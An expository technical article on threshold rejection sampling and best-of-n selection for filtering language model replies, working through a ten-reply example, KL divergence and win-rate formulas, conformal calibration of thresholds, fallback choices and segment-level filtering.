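# Threshold rejection sampling and best-of-n selection as filters on language model outputs

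## The two filters and a ten-reply example

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one at random, so the same question can produce a good answer on one draw and a useless or harmful one on the next. A developer who can score replies automatically can take advantage of this variation without changing the model, by drawing more than one reply, scoring each one, and showing the user only a reply that scores well.

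Two filters are in common use. A *threshold filter* redraws until a reply scores at or above a fixed level, then returns that reply. *Best-of-n* selection draws n replies and returns the one with the highest score. Their code differs by a few lines, but they have quite different effects on the mix of replies users see. They also differ in how much sampling they require, how varied the replies are, and how much damage a faulty score can do.

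### The base model and the score

The *base model* is the model whose outputs the developer filters. For this purpose, it is a probability distribution over replies to one prompt, with settings such as the sampling temperature already included. It can be a finished chat assistant, not just a raw pretrained model.

The *score* is a number given to a reply, where higher is better. It usually comes from one of three sources. A *verifier* checks the reply against something known. The experiments in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), for example, use a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. A *classifier* estimates the probability that a text has some property, such as being toxic. A *reward model* predicts which replies people would prefer. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that emits a single number, and train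 the resulting model on pairs of replies that human annotators have compared (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

When a reward model learns from annotators' comparisons, the data determine only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score fits the annotators' choices equally well, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. Such a shift doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the replies. But it can make a threshold filter pass far more or far fewer replies, because that filter compares each score with a fixed number.

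*True quality* is what the developer wants the score to measure. The two can differ, since a reward model can overrate a confident but false reply, and a verifier can pass a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. The example below assumes that the score ranks the replies in order of true quality.

### The two procedures

To run a threshold filter:

1. Fix a threshold on the score.
2. Draw one reply from the base model and score it.
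3. If the score is at or above the threshold, return the reply and stop.
4. Otherwise discard the reply and go back to step 2.

The *acceptance rate*, p, is the probability that a single draw passes. It depends on the prompt and the threshold, and the filter needs 1/p draws on average to accept one.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ran a threshold filter on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A classifier rated each continuation for toxicity, and the filter returned the first one rated below 0.01. Subtracting the rating from 1 gives a score on which higher is better, with the threshold at 0.99. To save computation, they allowed at most four draws. If none passed, the filter returned the least toxic of the four, which is best-of-4 selection.

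Best-of-n runs as follows:

1. Choose n.
2. Draw n replies to the same prompt from the base model, independently of one another.
3. Score all n.
4. Return the reply with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-n selection uses a fixed number of draws and always returns one of the candidates, even when all of them are poor. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it in a question-answering system that browses the web. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest, which took more computation per question but no additional training.

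### Ten replies

Suppose a prompt has ten possible replies, each with a probability of 10% under the base model. The score ranks them from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). The replies ranked 1 and 2 are unacceptable, and the rest are acceptable.

If the threshold is the score of rank 3, eight of the ten replies pass, so the acceptance rate p is 0.8. The filter returns rank 3 on the first draw with probability 10%. It can also reject the first draw (20%) and return rank 3 on the second, which adds 2%, or reject twice and return it on the third, which adds 0.4%. The full series sums to 12.5%, and every other passing reply has the same probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, in general, the filter divides a passing reply's base probability by p and gives a failing reply zero probability.

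For best-of-4 the quickest route goes through the worst case. The highest of four draws has rank k or lower only if all four draws do, which happens with probability (k/10)⁴. Subtracting the chance that the highest draw has rank k−1 or lower leaves the probability that best-of-4 returns rank k exactly:

(k⁴ − (k−1)⁴) / 10⁴

For rank 10 this is (10,000 − 6,561)/10,000, or 34.39%. For rank 3 it is (81 − 16)/10,000, or 0.65%. An unacceptable reply comes out only when all four draws have rank 1 or 2, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

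| Rank | Base model | Threshold filter | Best-of-4 | Best-of-4 relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unacceptable) | 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 2 (unacceptable) | 10% | 0% | 0.15% | 0.015 |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.65% | 0.065 |
| 4 | 10% | 12.5% | 1.75% | 0.175 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 3.69% | 0.369 |
| 6 | 10% | 12.5% | 6.71% | 0.671 |
| 7 | 10% | 12.5% | 11.05% | 1.105 |
| 8 | 10% | 12.5% | 16.95% | 1.695 |
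| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 24.65% | 2.465 |
| 10 | 10% | 12.5% | 34.39% | 3.439 |

The threshold filter removes a set of replies and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, so ranks 3 and 10 remain equally likely. Best-of-4 reweights all ten replies. Rank 10 becomes about 53 times as likely as rank 3, although both are acceptable, and ranks 3 to 6 together fall from 40% of the output before filtering to 12.8%. Every reply remains possible, so a service that handled a million such prompts would still return about 1,600 unacceptable replies on average. Increasing n reduces that number quickly but never to zero.

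The reweighting benefits a user who wants one answer if rank 10 really is a better answer than rank 3. But if the ranks above 2 reflect little more than which phrasings the reward model scores highly, best-of-4 has discarded most of the acceptable variety without improving the answers.

### Four measures

The ten replies also give a small number for each of the quantities that researchers use to compare filters.

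The *quantile rank* of a reply, u, is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher than it does. In the ten-reply example, the reply with rank 7 has u = 0.7. Real models can produce an enormous number of replies, and if no two scores tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the score's units. Beirami and colleagues base their derivation on this fact. Sampling a reply is then equivalent to picking a random point between 0 and 1, and best-of-n to picking n such points and keeping the largest.

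The *probability ratio* is a reply's probability after filtering divided by its probability under the base model. The ratio is 12.5/10, or 1.25, for every reply that passes the threshold filter. Under best-of-4, it ranges from 0.001 to 3.439 (last column of the table).

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a filter has moved the distribution. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability ratio over the replies that the filter returns, measured in nats. For the threshold filter, the logarithm is always ln 1.25, so the divergence is 0.22 nats. For best-of-4, it is 0.63 nats, just under the upper bound of ln 4 − 3/4 given by a standard formula.

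Any filter that never returns ranks 1 and 2 must move the distribution away from the base model. A program that always returned rank 10 would also meet that requirement, but it would move the distribution by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of all distributions that always satisfy such a constraint, the threshold filter's is the closest to the base model by this measure, so the minimum in the example is 0.22 nats.

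The *win rate* is the probability that a filtered reply scores above a fresh reply from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. A reply of rank 7 beats six of the ten possible opponents and ties with one, so it wins 65% of the time. The average win rate of the replies each filter returns is 60% for the threshold filter and 79.7% for best-of-4, compared with 50% for unfiltered replies. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer this measure to the average true reward because they consider it closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models, which is by comparing pairs.

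A win rate depends heavily on who judges. If one model writes 65 answers, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of 64 should beat a fresh one about 98% of the time when the reward model that picked it is also the judge. When Nakano and colleagues tested their largest model, people preferred its best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones only 68% of the time.

The figures of 60% and 79.7% are for one threshold and one value of n, so they don't establish that best-of-n is the stronger filter. With the threshold raised to rank 9, the threshold filter returns ranks 9 and 10 half the time each, wins 90% of its comparisons, moves the distribution by 1.61 nats and needs five draws on average. The strength of both filters is adjustable, but the threshold filter always gives equal probability to every rank at or above its cut-off, while best-of-n gives more probability to each higher rank.

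### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Anyone who looks up these methods will soon meet the phrase "rejection sampling", and it can refer to either.

Rejection sampling is a statistical method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The statistician draws from an easier distribution, accepts the draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the target probability to the easier one, and redraws after a rejection. Accepted draws then follow the target exactly. The threshold filter is the simplest case, in which the acceptance probability is 1 for a reply that passes and 0 for one that fails. Kim and colleagues use the term in this sense. Their sampler draws from a language model until it gets a text that meets a hard constraint, such as including a specified string, and returns that text. Because an ordinary model rarely meets such a constraint, they first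 train a second model that meets it more often and draw from that model instead. This requires fewer draws, but the accepted texts no longer exactly match the original proportions.

Much of the language model literature uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n selection, with or without training on the selected replies. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes "rejection sampling fine-tuning", which samples K replies to each prompt, picks the one with the highest reward, and trains the model on the selected replies. No reply has to meet a threshold, so the best of K poor replies still enters the training data. Nakano and colleagues use "rejection sampling" for best-of-n without further training. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on human feedback, uses the term only for the version that ends in fine-tuning and calls the other best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues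 treat both filters as forms of rejection sampling and call the threshold version "rewind-and-repeat".

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, point out the clash between the two meanings of "rejection sampling" and try to reconcile them. Their sampler accepts a reply with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score, r_max is the highest score among the candidates, and β sets how far to trust the reward model. With a very large β, the sampler accepts everything. As β approaches zero, it accepts only the top scorer, and they equate this limit with what *Llama 2* calls rejection sampling. The two match because in practice they estimate the acceptance probability from a batch of 64 draws. If r_max were the highest score over all possible replies, the sampler at this limit would return rank 10 every time in the example above,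 while best-of-4 returns it about a third of the time.

More recent work on reasoning and coding often uses "rejection sampling" to mean filtering by a threshold again, now to select training data. In *Is it RL or Data?*, rejection-sampling fine-tuning means training on the completions that the verifier marks correct. The coding experiments in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) keep the 9,294 solutions that an evaluator model scored at 8 or more.

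Lambert's chapter compares two ways of selecting replies from a grid of scores for five prompts with four replies each. Taking the best reply to each prompt selects scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores in the whole grid, which here is the same as applying a threshold of 0.7, selects two replies to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best reply scored only 0.6. A threshold applies the same minimum score to every reply, so difficult prompts can drop out of the data, whereas best-of-n keeps one reply to every prompt even if it is poor.

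A method's name is not enough to tell which filter a paper used. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) has a step named "Best-of-N Rejection Sampling" that uses both in sequence. It picks the highest-scoring of several reasoning traces for each training case, then keeps that trace only if its score is above zero.

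## How to set and run a threshold filter

A threshold filter requires a threshold, a limit on the number of draws, and a fallback to return if no draw passes within that limit. The threshold determines the acceptance rate p on each prompt. That rate determines how far the filter shifts the output distribution from the base model's and how long the filter takes.

### The output distribution

In the ten-reply example, the chances of returning rank 3 on the first draw, the second and so on summed to 12.5%. For any passing reply y, with probability base(y) under the base model, the same sum is

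base(y) × (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = base(y) / p

The result is the base model's distribution conditioned on passing, called the *filtered distribution*. It preserves the relative probabilities of passing outputs. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences pass, the first is still exactly 100 times as likely after filtering. The base model's weaknesses survive in the same way. If it is 20 times as likely to produce a vague answer as a precise one, and both pass, that ratio stays the same after filtering.

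The probability ratio is 1/p for every reply the filter returns, so the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p).

To see why no other distribution over passing replies is closer to the base model, let q be any distribution that gives failing replies zero probability. On passing replies base(y) equals p × filtered(y), so ln(q(y)/base(y)) equals ln(q(y)/filtered(y)) + ln(1/p). Averaging both sides over replies drawn from q gives

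KL(q, base) = KL(q, filtered) + ln(1/p)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So q's divergence from the base model is at least ln(1/p), and it equals ln(1/p) only when q is the filtered distribution. In the ten-reply example, the program that always returns rank 10 is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, from the filtered distribution. Adding the filtered distribution's 0.22 nats from the base model gives the 2.30 nats found earlier.

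The filtered distribution also arises in reinforcement learning. A common training objective gives a model a reward of 1 for each answer that a verifier marks correct and subtracts β times the model's divergence from the base model. The ideal solution multiplies the base probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that this solution becomes the filtered distribution as β approaches zero.

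### One threshold for every prompt, or a quantile for each

The simplest choice is one absolute threshold for all prompts, which makes the size of the shift vary by prompt. A toxicity filter might pass 98% of the replies to a gardening question, a shift of 0.02 nats, and rarely need a second draw. If a prompt quotes an abusive argument and asks the model to continue it, the same threshold might pass 5%, a shift of 3.0 nats, and take 20 draws on average. Developers usually want this from a safety rule, since the filter mainly changes the output where the base model often produces toxic replies.

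Alternatively, the filter can accept a fixed share of replies to each prompt, such as the top 20% by score. The shift is then ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on every prompt, and each accepted reply takes five draws on average. But the filter discards four-fifths of the replies to the gardening question, nearly all of them harmless. On the abusive prompt, three-quarters of the replies it accepts would have failed the absolute threshold.

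A quantile threshold makes more sense than an absolute one when scores aren't comparable between prompts. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which provide little information about whether a score of 2 on one prompt is as good as a score of 2 on another. An absolute threshold on such a score can therefore be too low for one topic and too high for another. A verifier's pass or fail, or a well-calibrated probability from a classifier, doesn't have this problem.

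Using a quantile as the threshold also requires estimating it for each prompt from the base model's own replies. With 9 pilot draws and the threshold at the second-highest score, the acceptance rate averages 20%, but its standard deviation is 12 percentage points. With 99 draws and the threshold at the 20th-highest score, the standard deviation falls to 4 points. That many pilot draws are reasonable for building a training set, where each prompt needs many replies anyway, but hard to justify for a chat service that sees most prompts once.

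### When the filter makes errors

The distribution above is conditioned on the filter accepting a reply, but the filter can accept bad replies and reject good ones. Suppose 2% of the base model's replies are bad, and the filter rejects 90% of the bad replies and 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 draws, 200 are bad, and 20 of those pass. Of the 9,800 good ones, 9,702 pass. The acceptance rate is 97.2%, and 20 of the 9,722 accepted replies, or 0.21%, are bad.

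Drawing more replies doesn't lower the 0.21%, because every accepted reply comes from the same filtered distribution, whichever draw it came from. More draws only make it more likely that at least one reply is accepted. To lower the figure, the developer has to change what the filter accepts. A stricter threshold usually helps, but it also rejects more good replies, and it can make the figure worse if the score ranks some bad replies near the top. Adding a second classifier with the same error rates would cut the figure to about 0.02%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's, which is probably not true of two classifiers trained on similar data.

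The error rate after filtering also depends on the prompt. With these detection rates, the filter multiplies the odds of a bad reply by 0.10/0.99, or about a tenth, regardless of the initial odds. If half of the base model's replies to a prompt are bad, 9% of the returned replies will be bad. If 90% are bad, 48% of the returned replies will be. A filter that looks excellent on ordinary traffic can therefore do poorly against a user who has found a prompt that makes the base model give mostly bad replies, even if the classifier is no less accurate on that prompt.

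### Calibrating the threshold on labelled samples

To choose a threshold from data, a developer collects prompts like those the filter will handle, draws replies from the base model with the deployment settings, scores them, and has people or a more reliable checker label each reply good or bad. Simply choosing the least strict threshold that meets the target error rate in the sample can give a true error rate higher than the measured one, because the threshold may have met the target by chance.

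*Conformal risk control* corrects for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assign each labelled example a loss, no greater than some maximum B, that depends on the threshold. For n examples and a target α, the method takes the least strict threshold at which

(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B assumes that the next, unseen example has the worst possible loss. For a system that draws one reply and either shows or withholds it, the loss is 1 if it shows a bad reply and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. With 999 labelled replies and a target of 1%, at most 9 bad replies may pass the threshold. With fewer than 99 labelled replies, no threshold qualifies even if no bad reply passes, and the method falls back to the strictest setting available.

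The expected loss on a new example is guaranteed to be at most α, however good or bad the score is. The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn independently from the same traffic. A new base model, a changed system prompt or users who learn to get around the filter would break that condition. The loss must also never increase as the threshold becomes stricter, meet the target at the strictest setting, and satisfy a technical condition on how it behaves at its jumps.

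*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the expectation averages over calibration samples as well as new examples. A developer with an unlucky calibration sample may therefore get an error rate above the target. The guarantee also doesn't cover each prompt separately, so a low error rate on common requests can hide a high one on rare requests.

A stronger guarantee keeps the risk below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) obtains one with Learn-Then-Test, which tests each candidate threshold as a hypothesis. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses Learn-Then-Test to filter claims from a vision-language model's answers, choosing the least strict threshold whose upper confidence bound meets the target. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic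 form adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed risk. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, that is 3.4 percentage points, so a target of 5% requires an observed rate of 1.6% or less. Conformal risk control adds about 0.1 points at the same sample size.

#### The error rate among accepted replies

The loss above counts bad replies as a share of all draws, including those the system withholds. If a filter redraws until a reply passes, users see only accepted replies, so the relevant figure for them is the share of accepted replies that are bad. If 0.2% of draws are both bad and accepted, that share is 0.21% when the acceptance rate p is 97.2%, but 4% when p is 5%.

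The share of bad replies among those accepted can also rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first is bad. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 leaves only the bad reply, so the error rate rises from one in three to 100%. This violates the condition on the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, their method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

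One remedy is to replace each example's loss at a given threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The replaced loss never rises as the threshold tightens, which restores the guarantee, but the resulting threshold may be needlessly strict if the original loss fluctuates a lot. Smoothing only the average loss curve is less conservative, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this method's guarantee holds only in the limit of many examples.

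In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) apply the first remedy to the filtered distribution. For each calibration prompt, they draw 20 replies and compute the average loss among those that pass at each threshold. They also add an abstention that has zero loss, always passes, and holds a fixed 10% of the probability before filtering, so the average is defined even when no reply passes. They then replace each prompt's loss curve as described, average the curves over prompts, and apply the usual correction.

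The finite-sample guarantee covers a system that draws as many replies to a new prompt as it drew for each calibration prompt, then picks at random among the replies that pass and a weighted option to abstain. If the filter instead redraws indefinitely, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration draws per prompt grows. On biographies and competition mathematics written by Llama 3.3 70B, the error rates met their targets, and the correction for non-monotone losses had little downside.

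For models that make one prediction per case and may abstain, Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, keeps the simple rule and uses its *stability* to bound how far the average loss can exceed the target α. Stability is how much the chosen threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. If K is the largest such move, counted in ranks of the sorted scores, the excess is at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled examples. For a target of 5%, 999 examples and an average K of 5, the bound is 0.95 percentage points. The loss is averaged over all cases, so among accepted predictions the excess can be larger by a factor of 1/p, where p is the acceptance rate. A developer with a low acceptance rate should allow for that.

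All these methods work better when the score takes many values. Language models asked for a confidence score tend to give the same few round numbers, so a small change in the threshold can accept or reject many replies at once. Emmenegger and colleagues add random noise of up to 0.01 to each claim's score to break ties.

### Running time

The average of 1/p draws hides a wide spread. After K draws, the probability that none has passed is (1 − p)^K.

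| Acceptance rate | KL divergence (nats) | Mean draws | Nothing accepted in 10 draws | Nothing accepted in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 1.02 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 1.61 | 5 | 10.7% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 3.00 | 20 | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 5.30 | 200 | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 0.23% | 6.07 | 435 | 97.7% | 79.4% |

The last two rows use acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues measured. Only 0.23% of short texts from the model Gemma 2B contained the word "amazing", so a developer would need a budget of 2,000 draws to be 99% sure of getting such a text. In their other test, a fine-tuned GPT-2 continued stories that opened badly for the characters, and only 0.5% of its endings scored above 0.98 for positive sentiment.

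Hard prompts can use a large share of the draws even when they are rare. Suppose 95% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 98% and the other 5% have a rate of 5%. The average is then 1.97 draws per prompt, and the hard prompts use half of all draws. To estimate this average, a developer should calculate 1/p for each prompt, where p is its acceptance rate, and average the results. Inverting the average acceptance rate of 93% would give only about 1.07 draws. Hard prompts can also cause long waits, since one in 20 of them needs more than about 58 draws.

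Drawing replies in parallel shortens the wait, but several replies in a batch may pass. The filter must then choose among them without using their scores, for example by taking the first in a fixed order. Returning the highest-scoring reply would turn the filter into a version of best-of-n, and returning whichever finishes first would favour short replies. Redrawing requires random sampling, because a model that always chooses its most likely token will generally produce the same rejected reply again.

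Stating the filter's rule in the prompt is an easy way to raise the acceptance rate, but it also changes the distribution of outputs being filtered. When Kim and colleagues prompted a model to use the word "amazing", it tended to put the word near the start of the text, whereas the word was spread more evenly through texts filtered from the unprompted model.

### What to return when nothing passes

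Any service with a time limit needs to cap the number of draws at some K. If at least one of the K draws passes, the first to pass still follows the filtered distribution. The cap distorts the output only in the remaining (1 − p)^K of cases, where no draw passes, and the distortion depends on the fallback.

*Abstaining* means returning no answer or passing the request to a person. It preserves the relative proportions of the answers returned for each prompt, but changes the mix of prompts that get answered. With the traffic described above and a cap of ten draws, about 60% of hard prompts go unanswered, so they make up 5% of requests but only 2% of answers. The error rate among answers will look better partly because of this shift. *IntroConformal* and the method of Emmenegger and colleagues both count an abstention as zero loss, so a filter that never answers would have zero loss, and any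 report of the error rate has to include the abstention rate.

A *fixed refusal* gives the user a standard sentence instead of silence, but the base model would almost never write that sentence word for word. On a prompt with p = 5% and a cap of ten samples, the refusal appears 60% of the time. If its exact wording had a probability of one in a billion under the base model, the KL divergence would rise from 3.0 to about 13 nats, so ln(1/p) no longer describes the system as a whole. The KL divergence is a poor guide to harm here, since the refusal may be the safest thing the service could return.

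The third option is to return the *best of the K rejected* replies. The user always gets an answer, but on hard prompts it is often one that failed the threshold. With a cap of four, which Welbl and colleagues used for their toxicity filter, a prompt with p = 5% gets a rejected reply 81% of the time. In those cases the system runs best-of-4 on failing replies, which favours the ones just below the threshold. That is a reasonable compromise if the score measures style or helpfulness and a slightly worse answer is better than none. If the threshold is meant to block dangerous instructions, the fallback returns them on the prompts where the base model is most likely to produce them.

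A developer can also build abstention into the sampling. The method of Emmenegger and colleagues gives it a 10% chance at each draw, so the overall probability of abstaining is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p), where p is the chance that a model output passes the threshold. For p = 5% this is 69%, not far from the 60% that a cap of ten draws gives. Building in abstention makes the calibration mathematics work, but the filter still abstains 10% of the time on easy prompts with p = 98%, where the cap would almost never trigger.

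Whether to abstain or return a flawed answer on a hard prompt is a matter of judgement. Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that deletes doubtful claims from a single reply. On mathematics, when their method returned a solution, it was more often complete. On biographies, a language model judge gave the earlier method a higher average score when abstentions were counted, apparently because it scored heavily edited answers above "I don't know". They caution that users may not rate the answers the same way.

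### Thresholds on partial replies

A filter on whole replies finishes writing each one before rejecting it, even if the first sentence was already hopeless. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, save much of that work by accepting or rejecting a reply in segments:

1. The base model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, which often marks the start of a new idea. A length limit, such as 32 tokens, stops segments that run on.
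2. A reward model scores the prompt and all the text so far, including the new segment.
3. If the score reaches the current threshold, the sampler keeps the segment. If it falls short by d, the sampler keeps it with probability exp(−d/β).
4. If the sampler rejects the segment, it redraws that segment only and leaves the earlier text alone.

The threshold rises steadily through the reply because longer texts tend to score higher. In the experiments β was 0.7, so a segment that fell short by 0.7 had a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that fell short by 2.1 had a 5% chance. With these settings some segments below the threshold are accepted, so it doesn't ensure a minimum reward, although Li and colleagues write that it does. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes a strict threshold.

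Generating 100 replies from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters took 76 minutes with the segment method, compared with 224 for rejection of whole replies. The segment method ran the base model about a third as often but the reward model twice as often. Its average reward was also higher, at 8.30 against 7.68, though the reward model that gave these scores had also guided the sampling. GPT-4, used as an outside judge, scored the segment method higher by a smaller margin, 6.28 to 5.79 on a ten-point scale.

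Even with a strict threshold, filtering by segments can produce a different distribution from filtering whole replies. Suppose a model starts with opening A or opening B, each half the time, and 10% of continuations are acceptable after A and 90% after B. A filter on whole replies accepts 5% of all draws as replies starting with A and 45% as replies starting with B, so one in ten returned replies starts with A. A segment filter that accepts both openings keeps whichever is drawn first and redraws only the continuation, so half of its replies start with A. Every reply it returns is acceptable, but its distribution is 1.20 nats from the base model's, when 0.69 nats would have been enough to make every reply acceptable.

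Kim and colleagues describe the same effect for single tokens. If a developer blocks the word "malaria" whenever the model is about to write it, the model will still write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" as often as before, and must then finish the sentence some other way. A filter on whole texts makes that opening rarer, because it rejects many texts that begin that way.

A segment filter would match the whole-reply distribution only if it accepted each opening in proportion to the probability that a continuation from it passes. In the example, it would be nine times as likely to keep B as A. Estimating that probability normally requires many trial continuations, which would use up the computation saved by filtering segments.

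Cascade Reward Sampling avoids the heavy computation with two approximations. Its target is the base distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β), so the exact weight for a partial text is the average of exp(reward/β) over all possible continuations. Li and colleagues first replace this with the exponential of the average reward, then replace the average reward with the reward model's score for the partial text.

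The first step ignores how much the outcomes vary. If one opening always leads to a reward of 5 and another leads to 3 or 7 with equal chance, the exact weights at β = 0.7 favour the second by almost 9 to 1, while the approximation treats them as equal. For the second step, Li and colleagues offer evidence that scores at the ends of their segments correlate strongly with scores for finished replies. This supports using the method to get high-scoring text quickly, but a strong correlation is not enough to preserve the base model's proportions. A final check on the whole reply wouldn't restore them, because in the example with openings A and B, every reply would pass and half would still start with A.

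## How best-of-n changes the output distribution

In best-of-n, the developer chooses n, which alone determines the size of the shift in the output distribution if no two replies have the same score. The model, prompt and score don't affect it. With a threshold filter, the developer chooses a cut-off score instead, and the size of the shift varies from prompt to prompt.

### The density

Best-of-n keeps the largest of n quantile ranks, each a random point between 0 and 1. All n are at or below u with probability uⁿ, and the slope of uⁿ gives the density of the returned reply's quantile rank:

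n·u^(n−1)

The base model's density is 1 everywhere, so n × u^(n−1) is also the probability ratio of a reply with quantile rank u. The factor u^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all score lower, and the factor n is there because any of the n draws could be the winner. Under best-of-4, a reply at the 50th percentile of the base model's scores has a ratio of 4 × 0.5³, or 0.5, and a reply at the 90th percentile has a ratio of 2.9.

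The ratio is highest at u = 1, where it equals n. No reply or set of replies can become more than n times as likely, because the filter must draw a reply before returning it. If the base model reveals a password once in a million replies, best-of-16 reveals it at most 16 times in a million, even if the score ranks those replies first.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over returned replies, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Integrating by parts gives that average:

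∫ n·u^(n−1)·ln u du = [uⁿ·ln u] − ∫ u^(n−1) du = −1/n

So the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate of best-of-n against a fresh reply is n/(n + 1). A reply with quantile rank u beats a fresh reply with probability u, so the win rate is the average of u over the replies that best-of-n returns.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Maximum probability ratio | Share of base-model replies that become likelier |
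|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 4 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 64 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.7% |

The last column is the share of replies whose ratio exceeds 1. For n = 16, these replies make up 17% of the base model's output and 95% of the filter's. The difference, 78 percentage points, is the total variation distance, which is the largest change in probability for any set of replies. Mroueh (2024) derives bounds for this and several other measures of distance in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*.

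Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, each doubling of a large n adds only about 0.69 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls this the method's main limitation and recommends reinforcement learning for larger shifts.

When n is small, each extra draw shifts the output distribution by a large step. One draw gives no shift, two give 0.19 nats and three give 0.43. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) describes n as a coarse control for this reason. Its soft version picks one of the n candidates at random, favouring higher scores, and a temperature sets how strongly. A cruder way to get a small shift is to vary n at random. Using a fair coin toss to choose between one and two draws for each prompt shifts the distribution by 0.04 nats.

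### From equality to upper bound

For several years researchers treated the KL formula as exact. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives it in a footnote and uses it to measure how far best-of-n had moved from a supervised baseline. At the same average reward, human labellers rated summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally, but the reinforcement-learning model was further from the baseline.

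Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the formula to place best-of-n results on the horizontal axis of their graphs. They fitted a curve relating reward to the square root of the KL divergence, using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the formula to define the KL distance for best-of-n. Defined that way, the distance is only n on a different scale, and comparing it with a divergence measured on a trained model makes sense only if the formula at least roughly matches the actual divergence for best-of-n.

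The OpenAI post's condition is that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. A language model's distribution over replies consists entirely of point masses, so the condition never strictly holds. The size of the resulting error depends on how large those masses are.

Beirami and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In their proof, each reply occupies an interval of points between 0 and 1, as wide as its probability under the base model. In the ten-reply example, rank 10 occupies the interval from 0.9 to 1. A reply whose interval runs from a to b has probability bⁿ − aⁿ under best-of-n, so it contributes

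(bⁿ − aⁿ) × ln((bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a))

to the true KL divergence. The formula instead integrates n·u^(n−1)·ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the interval, as if it mattered where in the interval the winning point fell. Higher points win more often, so the formula counts a shift towards the upper end of each interval, but every point in the interval stands for the same text.

The overcount for each reply is bⁿ − aⁿ times the KL divergence of the rising density inside the interval from a uniform one. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the true total over all replies is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

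In the ten-reply example, the true divergence of best-of-4 is 0.629 nats, and the formula gives 0.636. The formula overestimates only slightly because the density doesn't change much within an interval of width 0.1.

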